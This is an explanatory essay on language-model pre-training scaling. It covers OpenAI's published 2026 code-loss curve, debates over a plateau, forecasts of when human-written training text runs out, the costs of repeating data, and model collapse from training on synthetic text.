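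On this account, a chip shortage and an economic limit had held back pre-training, and both were temporary. Epoch's researchers expected the growth of post-training to become unsustainable in little more than a year, and GPT-6 to use more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. This prediction distinguished the account from the view that the scaling curve had flattened, since a developer that had seen it flatten would have had little reason to go back to larger base models.

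The best evidence for a real plateau came from xAI's Grok 4. xAI pre-trained it on more data than any previous model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers estimated its compute at 10²⁷ FLOP, though others thought 10²⁶ more likely. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University suggested that xAI had tried to get results by spending heavily, while its rivals had better algorithms. That is plausible, but the same explanation could be given for any disappointing run, and nobody outside xAI could check it without knowing Grok 4's loss.

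### Google's counter-claim

A developer first publicly claimed a large new gain from pre-training in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, wrote on X that the team had improved both pre-training and post-training. He called the pre-training improvement drastic and said that, contrary to the popular belief that scaling was over, the difference between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 was as large as any the team had seen.

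Vinyals was in a position to know, and his claim was specifically about pre-training, the stage that had supposedly stopped working. But he was promoting a product, and he gave no figures for loss or compute. A drastic jump could have come from a larger training run, cleaner data, a better design or all three. The public debate over whether pre-training was still producing gains continued for another year without any measurements of them.

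### OpenAI's losses

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, in support of a proposal for industry-wide limits based on perplexity. All the models predicted the same text, which *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes as a fixed, held-out snapshot of company code. In his post for OpenAI, Pachocki writes that he chose code because OpenAI's researchers now rely on that measure most.

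| Base model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | close to GPT-4 |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 | close to each other |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | roughly 0.82 |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 |
| The model that began solving open maths problems | about 0.76 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | far below GPT-5.2 |
| A later internal model | below GPT-6.2 Astra |

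The comparisons without numbers are Mowshowitz's readings of the graph. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who said his company's MAI-2 Base was "in the same ballpark". GPT-4's perplexity was about 2.5, which means it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. The model at 0.76 had a perplexity of about 2.1.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written with Tom Cunningham at the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the series of 13 models. The first line falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026, and the second falls by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out the latest internal model.

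The slow stretch was in one way even flatter than the first line. That line falls by 0.022 a year, or about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026, which is less than the 0.08 step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. Mowshowitz sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception, and that pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

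So people who said in 2024 that pre-training had stalled at OpenAI were right, and the stall lasted for more than a year after they said it, though those who said pre-training had ended were wrong. Raschka takes the series as confirmation that pre-training never plateaued and was merely boring compared with reinforcement learning. That goes too far, at least for OpenAI's main line of models, because the points for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, viewed alone, would look like a plateau.

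GPT-4.5 is the most informative point on the graph for the dispute about 2024. If its loss was close to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, then the run that had disappointed OpenAI's staff produced a loss that the company's later base models did not match for about a year. In that case, extra scale had lowered the loss, and the problem was turning that lower loss into a product worth its price. The graph does not show whether GPT-4.5 was exactly on the curve or somewhat above it, because OpenAI did not publish the model's training compute.

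Some points on the flat part of the graph may also not represent failures to improve pre-training. A developer can build several releases on one base model, or on a smaller one that costs less to run. Equal losses for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 might therefore mean that OpenAI learned to reach the same loss at lower cost, which would be progress in pre-training that the graph doesn't show.

### Could the shape be an artefact?

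Toby Ord, the philosopher who calculated how poor the returns to scale are, worried on X that the graph's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it but does not rule it out. Measurement could distort the graph in several ways, not all in the same direction.

A change of tokenizer may have distorted the comparison. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and moved to o200k, which has a larger vocabulary, with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for the change. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. In that case, if OpenAI made no correction, a later model that scored 0.91 was better than GPT-4,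 and part of the apparent pause came from the change of tokenizer.

The same error could not produce the steep fall of 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. The error would make the total improvement since GPT-4 look too small. Suleyman suggests fixing this by reporting bits per byte. Testers add up the loss over the whole text, convert it to bits and divide by the file's size in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

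According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that the amount of held-out code is small. Bias is probably a greater danger here than random error. Every model predicts the same text, so any unusually hard files would raise all the scores together without changing the differences between models. But code often repeats, so a later training set may contain passages very like the test files even if the files themselves are excluded. OpenAI's researchers have also used this score for years to decide which training methods to keep. They will sometimes have kept a method because it suited this particular code, and a small test set makes that more likely.

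A shift in training data towards code would have a similar effect. Raschka expects some of the future gains in pre-training to come from finding how much code to include. A model trained on a higher proportion of code will predict OpenAI's code better, even if its predictions of novels or medical articles stay the same or get worse. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that performance on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the data it trained them on. If the mix changed between 2025 and 2026, the same caveat applies to the recent part of the graph.

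The only check from another developer comes from Microsoft, where Suleyman reported MAI-2 Base's score on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the numbers are directly comparable. A second developer has trained a base model with a loss well below GPT-4's, which makes it less likely that the fall comes from a peculiarity in OpenAI's training data. This single result confirms the level that GPT-5.6 Sol reached, but not the further drop to 0.76. To test Ord's worry properly, OpenAI could score the same 13 models on ordinary prose and on code from elsewhere, in bits per byte. If the improvement is general rather than an artefact of the codebase, it would appear there too.

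### How near is the floor?

Loss fell by 0.15, or 16%, from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76. The share of removable loss this represents is unknown because the lowest achievable loss is unknown.

| Assumed floor | Distance at 0.91 | Distance at 0.76 | Share of the distance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 37% |
| 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 56% |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 71% |

If the floor is 0.50, the model at 0.76 has further left to fall than its developers' models have fallen since GPT-4. If the floor is 0.70, the remaining distance is less than half of that fall. The published numbers are therefore consistent with a technology either in the middle of its development or near the end of it.

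The middle row comes from the fit to GPT-4's curve, whose floor was 0.92 bits per word, or 0.64 in the natural-logarithm units used here. That curve was also measured on OpenAI's internal code, but the code may have been different and a "word" may not be the same as a token here, so the figure is a hint at most. OpenAI's Pachocki expects new abilities to appear when losses reach 0.68 to 0.70, so he must believe the floor is lower than that, which is consistent with 0.64.

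### More compute or better methods?

OpenAI's graph plots loss against time, so it shows only the combined effect of more compute, better methods and changes in the data. Raschka asked for a plot of loss against training compute, which would separate these effects, at least if it marked each change of method.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration of 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, without dividing the credit between the two. It attributes a smaller part to automation, though it says AI systems contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Some evidence suggests that compute rose sharply. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors. According to leaked figures that Transformer cites, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about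 25,000 of the much older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days.

If one Blackwell chip does the work of ten A100s, a run as long as GPT-4's on four times as many chips would use 40 times the compute. On GPT-4's curve, which has an exponent of 0.12 and a floor of 0.64, that would lower the loss from 0.91 to about 0.81. Reaching 0.76 through compute alone would take roughly 800 times GPT-4's compute. On these assumptions, more hardware would explain roughly two-thirds of the fall from 0.91 to 0.76, and the rest would have to come from longer runs or better methods.

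Every input to this estimate could be off by a wide margin. Some of the chips' time may have gone to post-training, and a slightly different floor changes the answer severalfold. Still, the estimate shows that the steep fall of 2026 doesn't require a new kind of scaling law or a research breakthrough. If a company held its compute roughly level for three years and then multiplied it, the graph would show a long flat stretch and a sudden drop, even if the relation between loss and compute had never changed.

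OpenAI's losses do not support the 2024 prediction if it meant that the scaling curve itself bends. No published run larger than GPT-4 is known to have a loss above the earlier fit. The broader claim that larger base models had stopped improving was wrong, so that limit counts as passed, though developers changed their methods along the way. The shortage of chips and the better returns elsewhere did hold OpenAI back in 2025, and it relied on reasoning models until it had the hardware to train larger base models again.

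### What the loss leaves out

Some critics accept the measurements but object to what OpenAI concludes from them. PYMNTS, a business news site, contrasted Pachocki's proposal with a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove accuracy. A January 2026 paper, *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, supports that warning with a proof about a wide class of transformers. If such a model is correct and highly confident on a long enough input, there must be another input on which it is wrong but its log-perplexity is still close to zero. The paper confirms the effect with experiments in which a small transformer, trained for the study, and Google's Gemma 3 4B were asked to copy strings of zeros and ones.

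This is possible because the loss is an average. Suppose a model copying 10,000 digits gives the right digit a probability close to 1 every time except once, when it gives it one in a thousand and writes the wrong digit. That error adds 6.9 to the total loss but only 0.0007 to the average. The copy is still wrong, and one wrong character can break a computer program.

The theorem shows that such inputs exist, but not that they are common or that a base model with a loss of 0.76 is likely to be less accurate than one with a loss of 0.91. It is therefore a reason not to choose between two similar models by perplexity alone, but it does not weaken the evidence for a large improvement since 2025.

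Pachocki reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began once it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Mowshowitz believes the report but questions whether the lower loss caused the results, because everything about the models, including post-training, was improving over the same period. Loss would have fallen as mathematical ability improved even if the lower loss had contributed little to that improvement. Measuring its contribution would require applying the same post-training to two base models with different losses.

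### Hooker and the Stanford panel

OpenAI's loss measurements only partly address the objections of some of the most serious sceptics, who never claimed that the loss curve had bent. In her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), the computer scientist Sara Hooker, former head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argues that the link between compute and performance has become loose and unpredictable. Newer small models keep outperforming older large ones. She also stresses that scaling laws predict pre-training loss far better than they predict what a model can do.

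One of her comparisons is between Falcon 180B, a 2023 model from Abu Dhabi with 180 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3 8B, released the following year with 8 billion. The smaller model does better on common tests. Meta trained it on more text, about 15 trillion tokens to Falcon's 3.5 trillion, but used only about a fifth of the compute. By the rule of six times parameters times tokens, Llama took 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon 4 × 10²⁴. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from moving compute from parameters to text. A company that had spent its budget on size alone in 2023 would have lost most of its advantage within a year.

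Hooker's argument is strongest when applied to how developers should spend their next dollar. If better data and algorithms can deliver a fivefold saving in a year, a fivefold larger training run is a poor purchase, because a company that waits can get the same result for less. This limit is economic, though Hooker also questions whether lower loss brings new abilities. Developers' behaviour in 2025 fits the argument well. The steep fall of 2026 might fit it too, if better methods contributed more than the rough estimate above suggests.

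The argument's weakness is that developers can use a better method at any scale. When Baidu's researchers improved their models' design in 2017, the whole curve moved down without changing slope. If that holds for today's methods, a method that reaches a given loss with a fifth of the compute does so for everyone, and the company with the most compute still gets the lowest loss. Large runs then benefit from efficiency as well as small ones. Hooker's case is strongest for companies that need a particular level of ability at the lowest price, and weaker for the few that compete to have the best model.

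Hooker also sat on the 12-member panel behind the 2026 report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), so the report and Hooker's own view should not count as independent opinions. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances since 2021 but concludes that new, high-quality data is running short and that compute for the most advanced models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

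The report came out on 10 November 2026, twelve days before OpenAI's losses, and the panel predicted that it would be out of date by the time anyone read it. The panel described a shortage of data and a cost, and a falling loss at one of the richest AI companies is compatible with both. OpenAI could have paid too much for its improvement, or used up good text that it cannot replace. To refute the panel's economic claim, developers would have to earn back what the larger runs cost, and the panel found that AI "is not yet paying its way". The panel's claim about data is older, and it is easier to test because forecasters have predicted when the text would run out.

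## When text runs out, and training on repeated text

Forecasts of a data shortage follow from the Chinchilla result, under which the amount of text needed grows as the square root of training compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, with six operations per parameter for each token, a run of C FLOP needs

D = √(20 × C / 6) tokens.

The formula gives 58 trillion tokens and 2.9 trillion parameters for 10²⁷ FLOP, the compute that would have kept GPT-5 on OpenAI's earlier trend.

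Developers often use more text than that. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a company with many customers may train one on more text, even though a larger model would reach a slightly lower loss for the same training compute. Researchers call this overtraining. Llama 3 8B, the small model in Hooker's comparison, was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. The table shows what different ratios would mean for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

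| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (compute-optimal) | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion |
| 100 | 1.3 trillion | 129 trillion |
| 200 | 0.9 trillion | 183 trillion |
| 2,000 | 0.3 trillion | 577 trillion |

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from 2025, puts the growth of training compute at four to five times a year. The text needed for a compute-optimal run grows roughly with the square root of compute, so the largest such runs need about twice as much text each year. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that the world's stock of digital text was growing by only about 7% a year. In a later version, they found no lasting growth in Google's index of the web over the previous decade. Old pages may disappear about as fast as new ones appear, or Google may limit how many it keeps.

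If both trends continue, a quantity that doubles every year will eventually overtake one that grows by 7% a year, whatever their starting sizes, though the date is uncertain.

### The 2022 forecast

Villalobos and his co-authors, working with Epoch AI, separated high-quality text from the rest. They defined high-quality text as text that had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review for scientific papers, correction by volunteers for Wikipedia articles, or Reddit users' votes for links. Developers preferred such text because models trained on it performed better.

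To estimate how much high-quality text existed, the team looked at three well-known training sets. About half of their text came from web pages and other material written by internet users. Books made up 15–20%, scientific papers 10–20%, and code and news less than 10% each. The team then estimated the total amount of text in digitized books, papers and public code, and assumed that these sources would supply 30–50% of any high-quality set. This gave an estimate of 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion.

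Because the team assumed that web text could fill only a fixed share of the set, the limited supply of books and papers capped its total size, even though the web alone held far more text. The team estimated that there were between 69 trillion and 71,000 trillion words of text of every quality, and thought a single rich company such as Google could very likely obtain about 100 trillion. Reaching the top of the range would have required a worldwide effort to record people's phone calls, messages and video meetings.

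In October 2022, the largest training sets contained about 2 trillion words, and training sets had been growing by more than 50% a year. The team projected future growth both by extending the past trend and by calculating the compute-optimal amount of text for the computing power they expected developers to have.

| Stock of text | Median year of exhaustion, past trend | Median year of exhaustion, projected compute |
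|---|---|---|
| High-quality | mid-2024 | early 2024 |
| All quality levels | 2032 | 2040 |

For high-quality text, the 90% range ended before 2026 in both projections. People who say that AI was supposed to run out of data usually mean this forecast.

The forecasters doubted that this would stop progress. In a summary published that November, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), they said it was unrealistic to assume, as they had, that trends in data use and production would continue and that nobody would find a much more efficient way to use data. A poll of several Epoch staff gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. Their date marked when projected data use would exceed the supply, and they expected developers to react before then.

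An earlier analysis that they cited had set a much lower limit. Its author calculated that there was only enough high-quality text for a compute-optimal model 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla, which would have 112 billion parameters and need 2.2 trillion tokens. Meta passed that limit within two years by training Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, enough for a compute-optimal model of 750 billion parameters.

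### Why the date moved to 2028

In June 2024, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the stock of public, human-written text was 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that developers would fully use it between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Their estimate of the stock was almost thirty times the 2022 estimate of 9 trillion words, which is about 11 trillion tokens at roughly 0.8 English words per token.

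The new method started from the web instead of books. To estimate how many pages Google had indexed, the team measured how often each of 100 words, some common and some rare, appeared in a large sample of web pages, then compared those frequencies with the number of results Google reported for each word. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, compared with 75 billion in Common Crawl, the public archive from which many training sets come. The team judged that 10–40% of web text was good enough to train on.

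Two findings account for most of the increase in the estimate. First, carefully filtered web pages can produce better models than curated collections of books and papers. This removed the cap imposed by the old proportions and raised the stock of high-quality text fivefold. Second, training a model on the same text several times does little harm, which multiplied the effective stock by another two to five. The 300 trillion tokens therefore include repeats, and the number of distinct tokens is much smaller.

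Epoch did not say how many years each finding added, but the growth rate of training sets allows a rough estimate. Villalobos and colleagues found that training sets were growing by 0.38 orders of magnitude, or 2.4 times, a year. At that rate, they take 1.8 years to grow fivefold.

| Changed assumption | Effect | Calculated shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages count as high-quality | 5 times the stock | 1.8 years later |
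| Developers repeat text | 2 to 5 times the stock | 0.8 to 1.8 years later |
| Developers overtrain 5 times | 2.2 times the need | 0.9 years earlier |
| Developers overtrain 100 times | 10 times the need | 2.6 years earlier |

Better filtering and repetition together add 2.6 to 3.7 years, which is most of the move from 2024 to 2028. The rest presumably came from other changes in method. The 2028 date assumes 20 tokens per parameter, with no overtraining. Overtraining brings the date forward, but by less than the multiples suggest, because they refer to the ratio of tokens to parameters. For a fixed amount of compute, raising that ratio a hundredfold takes only ten times as much text, with a model one-tenth the size. Epoch's projections of 2027 for fivefold overtraining and 2025 for a hundredfold closely match the calculated shifts.

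Overtraining also reduces the size of the largest run the text can support, from about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter to about 6 × 10²⁷ at 100. How much developers gain from smaller models depends on how many customers they have, so a forecast of when text will run out depends partly on a forecast of customer numbers.

In 2025, Epoch AI brought the date forward, writing that developers could plausibly exhaust general-purpose public text before 2027. By then it estimated that training sets were growing by a factor of 2.7 a year. At that rate, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in spring 2024 would become about 180 trillion by autumn 2026, well inside the range for the whole stock. Epoch still expected training to keep growing until 2030, using images, video and synthetic (model-written) text. It also warned that training sets might grow more slowly as developers used more of their compute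 for reasoning, which needs little human-written text.

### What happens after the last new token

Models could keep improving for a while after new text ran out, because developers could still make them larger while keeping the text fixed. This lowers the size penalty in the Chinchilla formula. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, with 300 trillion tokens, this could improve a model as much as using up to a hundred times more compute with unlimited text. After that, the loss would level off.

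The same formula suggests the size of the data penalty, the loss that unlimited text would remove. With the full stock of 300 trillion tokens, the penalty is 0.036 under the published constants and 0.010 under the refitted ones, compared with 0.163 and 0.075 for Chinchilla. On either set of constants, training on the full stock would remove more than three-quarters of Chinchilla's data penalty. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because this extrapolates about two hundred times beyond Chinchilla's training set. Even when the penalty is small, much may remain to be learned, since the last few hundredths of the loss may reflect rare knowledge that people value.

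The average also hides shortages of particular kinds of text. A developer may have plenty of general web text but lack good mathematics, specialized code or text in a less widely used language. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) argue that high-quality data, not compute, is now the bottleneck. They point out that developers increasingly filter out most web text and repeat the best of what is left.

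### The value of a second pass

Researchers call one pass through a training set an epoch. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a way to count repeated text at less than its full value. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of extra passes after the first, the effective amount of data is

D′ = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

The constant R* controls how quickly repeats lose their value, and researchers find it by fitting the formula to training runs. When R is small, the effective amount of text is close to U × (1 + R), so an extra pass is worth nearly as much as new text. As R grows, each pass adds less, and the effective amount can never exceed U × (1 + R*). This amount replaces D in the Chinchilla formula.

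With an R* of 15, chosen here for illustration, the formula gives the following values for a set of one trillion tokens.

| Passes | Tokens read | Equivalent in new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1.0 trillion |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 7.8 trillion |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 14.9 trillion |
| no limit | no limit | 16 trillion |

Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for about four passes over the same text gave nearly the same loss as training on the same number of new tokens. Villalobos and colleagues put it as repetition making up for having as much as 75% less text, since four passes over a quarter of the text give the same total. Epoch used this finding to estimate that repetition multiplies the stock of text by two to five, and it was one of the main reasons the forecast date moved.

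### When repetition does harm

In this formula, an extra pass over the same text may not help, but it never increases the loss. In real training runs, extra passes can increase the loss on new text because the model memorizes its training set, including accidental details that don't appear elsewhere. This is called overfitting, and it happens sooner in large models than in small ones.

Lovelace and colleagues measured the harm by training hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters. They used between 50 million and 6 billion different tokens and up to 16 passes. First they fitted the Chinchilla formula to the runs with a single pass. Then they used it to predict the loss of the longer runs as if every pass had brought new text. The difference between that prediction and the measured loss was the cost of repetition. In its simplest form, their law is

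L = E + A / N^α + B / [U × (1 + R)]^β + P × R × N / U

The first three terms are the Chinchilla formula with repeated tokens counted in full. The last term is the penalty for overfitting, and P is its one fitted constant. Each extra pass lowers the data term and raises the penalty. Doubling the model's parameters doubles the penalty, as does halving the amount of unique text. A version with four constants fits better. In that version, the penalty grows more than proportionally with the number of repeats, so each additional pass adds a larger penalty than the one before.

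Under the older law, developers with a fixed collection of text should always repeat it more as compute grows, but under the new law, past some point, they should use a larger model and fewer passes. The researchers tested this by training the models that would be best under each of three laws, given the same text and compute. The table shows the results for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

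| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The difference between the first and last rows is 0.14 in loss. The largest model had more than twice as many parameters as any in the runs used to fit the law, so this was a real but short extrapolation. The new law's recommendations also gave the lowest perplexity in the two other settings tested, and the law fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' published runs better than their own formula did. Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a choice in how the earlier team analysed its data.

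Repeating text a few times probably harms a leading developer's models less than these experiments suggest. The 2.2-billion-parameter model had 4.4 parameters for every unique token. A model at the Chinchilla ratio has one parameter for every 20 tokens, which makes the penalty per repeat almost 90 times smaller under the simplest version of the law. The penalty becomes serious when developers keep enlarging their models after the supply of new text stops growing. Nobody has published a test of the law near the scale of a commercial model.

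### Squeezing more from the same text

Developers can reduce overfitting by changing how they train a model. The standard method is weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly towards zero at each training step. This makes it harder for the model to memorize particular passages. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times its usual strength cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

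In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. With suitable weight decay, the loss kept falling as they enlarged the model, following a power law towards a floor set by the data. They lowered that floor with an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are combined. The models make partly different mistakes, which tend to cancel out.

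With 200 million tokens, their best combination of repeated passes, weight decay, larger models and ensembles reached the same loss as their baseline would with 5.17 times as much text. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member must process each question, so the researchers trained a single model, one-eighth the ensemble's size, to imitate it. This model kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit. The methods also improved results on ordinary tests by 9%.

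These simple methods produced impressive gains, but Llama 3 was trained on 75,000 times as much text. Kim and colleagues' fits predict that the improvement persists with more data, but reaching that scale requires a long extrapolation. Even if the prediction holds, a fivefold saving in text would postpone exhaustion by less than two years, assuming the amount of text used continued to grow by 2.4 times a year. A permanent solution would have to improve efficiency every year.

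Some changes to a model's design also help. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, ran text through the same block of layers several times before making each prediction. This gives the model more steps of computation without adding parameters that could memorize the text. With ten passes over 100 million tokens, their model matched the best loss of a standard model with tuned weight decay, using 2.2 times less compute. Saving compute matters less when text is the scarcer resource, but the extra steps also reduced overfitting.

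A trained model can still benefit from its training text by looking it up. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) let models with up to 3 billion parameters search a collection of documents before answering. Searching documents from the models' own training set brought 72–92% of the benefit of searching documents they had never seen. After pre-training, models evidently still find it hard to recall much of the useful information in the text.

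### Text that developers cannot simply take

Developers are not necessarily allowed to use all the text on the public web. Website owners can block crawlers, the programs that collect pages, and publishers can demand payment. Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* describes licensing deals worth millions of dollars that OpenAI and Google made with platforms and publishers. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* (2024) also reports that the companies are racing to secure good sources. These restrictions reduce the supply of free text and favour companies that can pay.

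When usage grows by 2.4 times a year, losing half the usable text to restrictions brings exhaustion forward by only about ten months, and doubling the usable text delays it by the same amount. Restrictions could matter more for some kinds of text, such as news or scientific papers, where a few owners control much of the supply.

Using all private text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook held on the order of a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion) and messaging apps held about the same amount. Using it all would also seriously violate users' privacy, and no single company could obtain all of it because competitors own the platforms.

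Developers could also pay people to write. The team calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours every day could produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. This supports the objection in "AI as Normal Technology" that data never strictly runs out but gets more expensive. At that price, though, paying for writing makes sense only for small amounts of specialized text.

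Estimates of how much images and video would add to the stock of training data vary widely because there is no agreed way to convert them into text tokens. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues counted each image and each second of video as about 30 tokens. They therefore estimated the stock of images at a few hundred trillion tokens and video at about a quadrillion, too little to change their conclusion much. A year later, Epoch AI thought such data might increase the public stock tenfold or more, enough for training sets to keep growing until 2030. It added that this would help only if training on images and video improved useful abilities to a matching degree, which was uncertain.

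### The forecasts at the end of 2026

According to the 2022 forecast, developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. In one sense they may have done so, since any large developer could by now have trained on most of the books, papers and code it could obtain. But the expected slowdown did not follow. In 2024, Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens already exceeded the forecast's central estimate of the stock of high-quality text, though not its upper estimate of about 21 trillion. Developers avoided the limit by filtering web text more carefully and training on good text more than once.

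Developers do not publish how much text they used to train the largest models of 2026. Villalobos and colleagues put GPT-4's training compute at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies 13 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. On the rough estimate in the previous section, GPT-6 Astra took 40 times as much compute. That would mean about 80 trillion tokens at the same ratio, or 180 trillion at 100 tokens per parameter. Both figures are several times the entire high-quality stock in the 2022 forecast, but below the central estimate of 300 trillion from 2024.

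The losses of OpenAI's models on code also fell faster in 2026 than in the three years before, whereas a shortage of text that constrained training should have slowed the decline. Because these losses cover only code, they cannot rule out a shortage of other kinds of text. The wider limit, exhaustion of all public human text, counts as postponed. The 80% window for it opened in 2026, and the median date is still 2028. Epoch's more recent warning of exhaustion before 2027 cannot be confirmed or refuted without knowing what the largest developers trained on and how much of it people wrote.

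## Training on text written by models

Developers who run short of human text can also train on synthetic text, which a model has written or rewritten. Producing it takes only computing power, so its supply can grow as fast as compute does. Some synthetic text also enters training sets unintentionally, because people publish what chatbots write and crawlers collect it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) warned in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that using such text indiscriminately causes irreversible defects. They trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that the models first lost rare cases and then got worse in general, which they called model collapse. If model collapse were unavoidable, synthetic text could not make up for a shortage of human text, and the web would gradually become a worse source of training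 text.

### How rare cases disappear

The main cause is sampling, which would cause damage even if every model were perfect. For example, a training set of 10,000 sentences might contain 1,000 facts that appear once each. A perfect model would learn exactly how often each sentence occurs and generate 10,000 new sentences by sampling at those frequencies. By chance, some facts would appear two or three times and others not at all. The probability of missing any particular fact is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. The next model is trained only on the new sentences, so it cannot reproduce a fact they omit. The table continues the calculation for later generations, each trained only on the previous generation's text.

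| Generation | Facts remaining | Average mentions of each |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 632 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 469 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 268 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 158 | 6.3 |

On average, these facts still make up a tenth of the text, but the number of distinct facts keeps falling. A fact that started with 100 mentions is almost certain to remain in the text after all ten generations.

Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output has so little variety that it barely resembles the original. They prove that a perfect copier like the one above eventually repeats a single item forever, and that a bell curve repeatedly refitted to its own samples shrinks to zero width. Real models add further errors because a network may be unable to represent the text exactly and training may not find the best fit.

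"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" reports an experiment in which OPT-125m, a small pre-trained model from Meta, was trained further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The articles were cut into blocks of 64 tokens, and the model continued each block for another 64, which produced an artificial data set of the same size. Each later generation, up to the ninth, trained only on text generated by the one before it. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real articles. Training on generated text raised this by 20 to 28 points, or roughly 0.5 to 0.6 in loss. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails.

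In a second version of the experiment, each generation also received a random 10% of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly.

### Adding text instead of replacing it

Developers usually keep their old text when they collect more, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data with accumulating it. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories, then had each model write a new set of the same size to train the next. The new stories replaced the old ones in some series of models and were added to them in others. Loss rose in every series where the data was replaced, and stayed level or fell where it accumulated.

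Models trained on accumulated data also ran for more steps, which may explain some of the falls. To check whether the amount of text made the difference, the team grew an entirely synthetic dataset to the same size. Models trained on it still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories mattered. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those original stories, so the experiment tested the effect of copying errors more than the value of human text.

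The team also proved a result for linear regression, where a model fits a linear relationship to noisy examples. Each model's predictions, with fresh noise added, become examples for the next. If c is the first model's error, the error at generation n is

c × n when each set replaces the last, and

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) when the sets accumulate.

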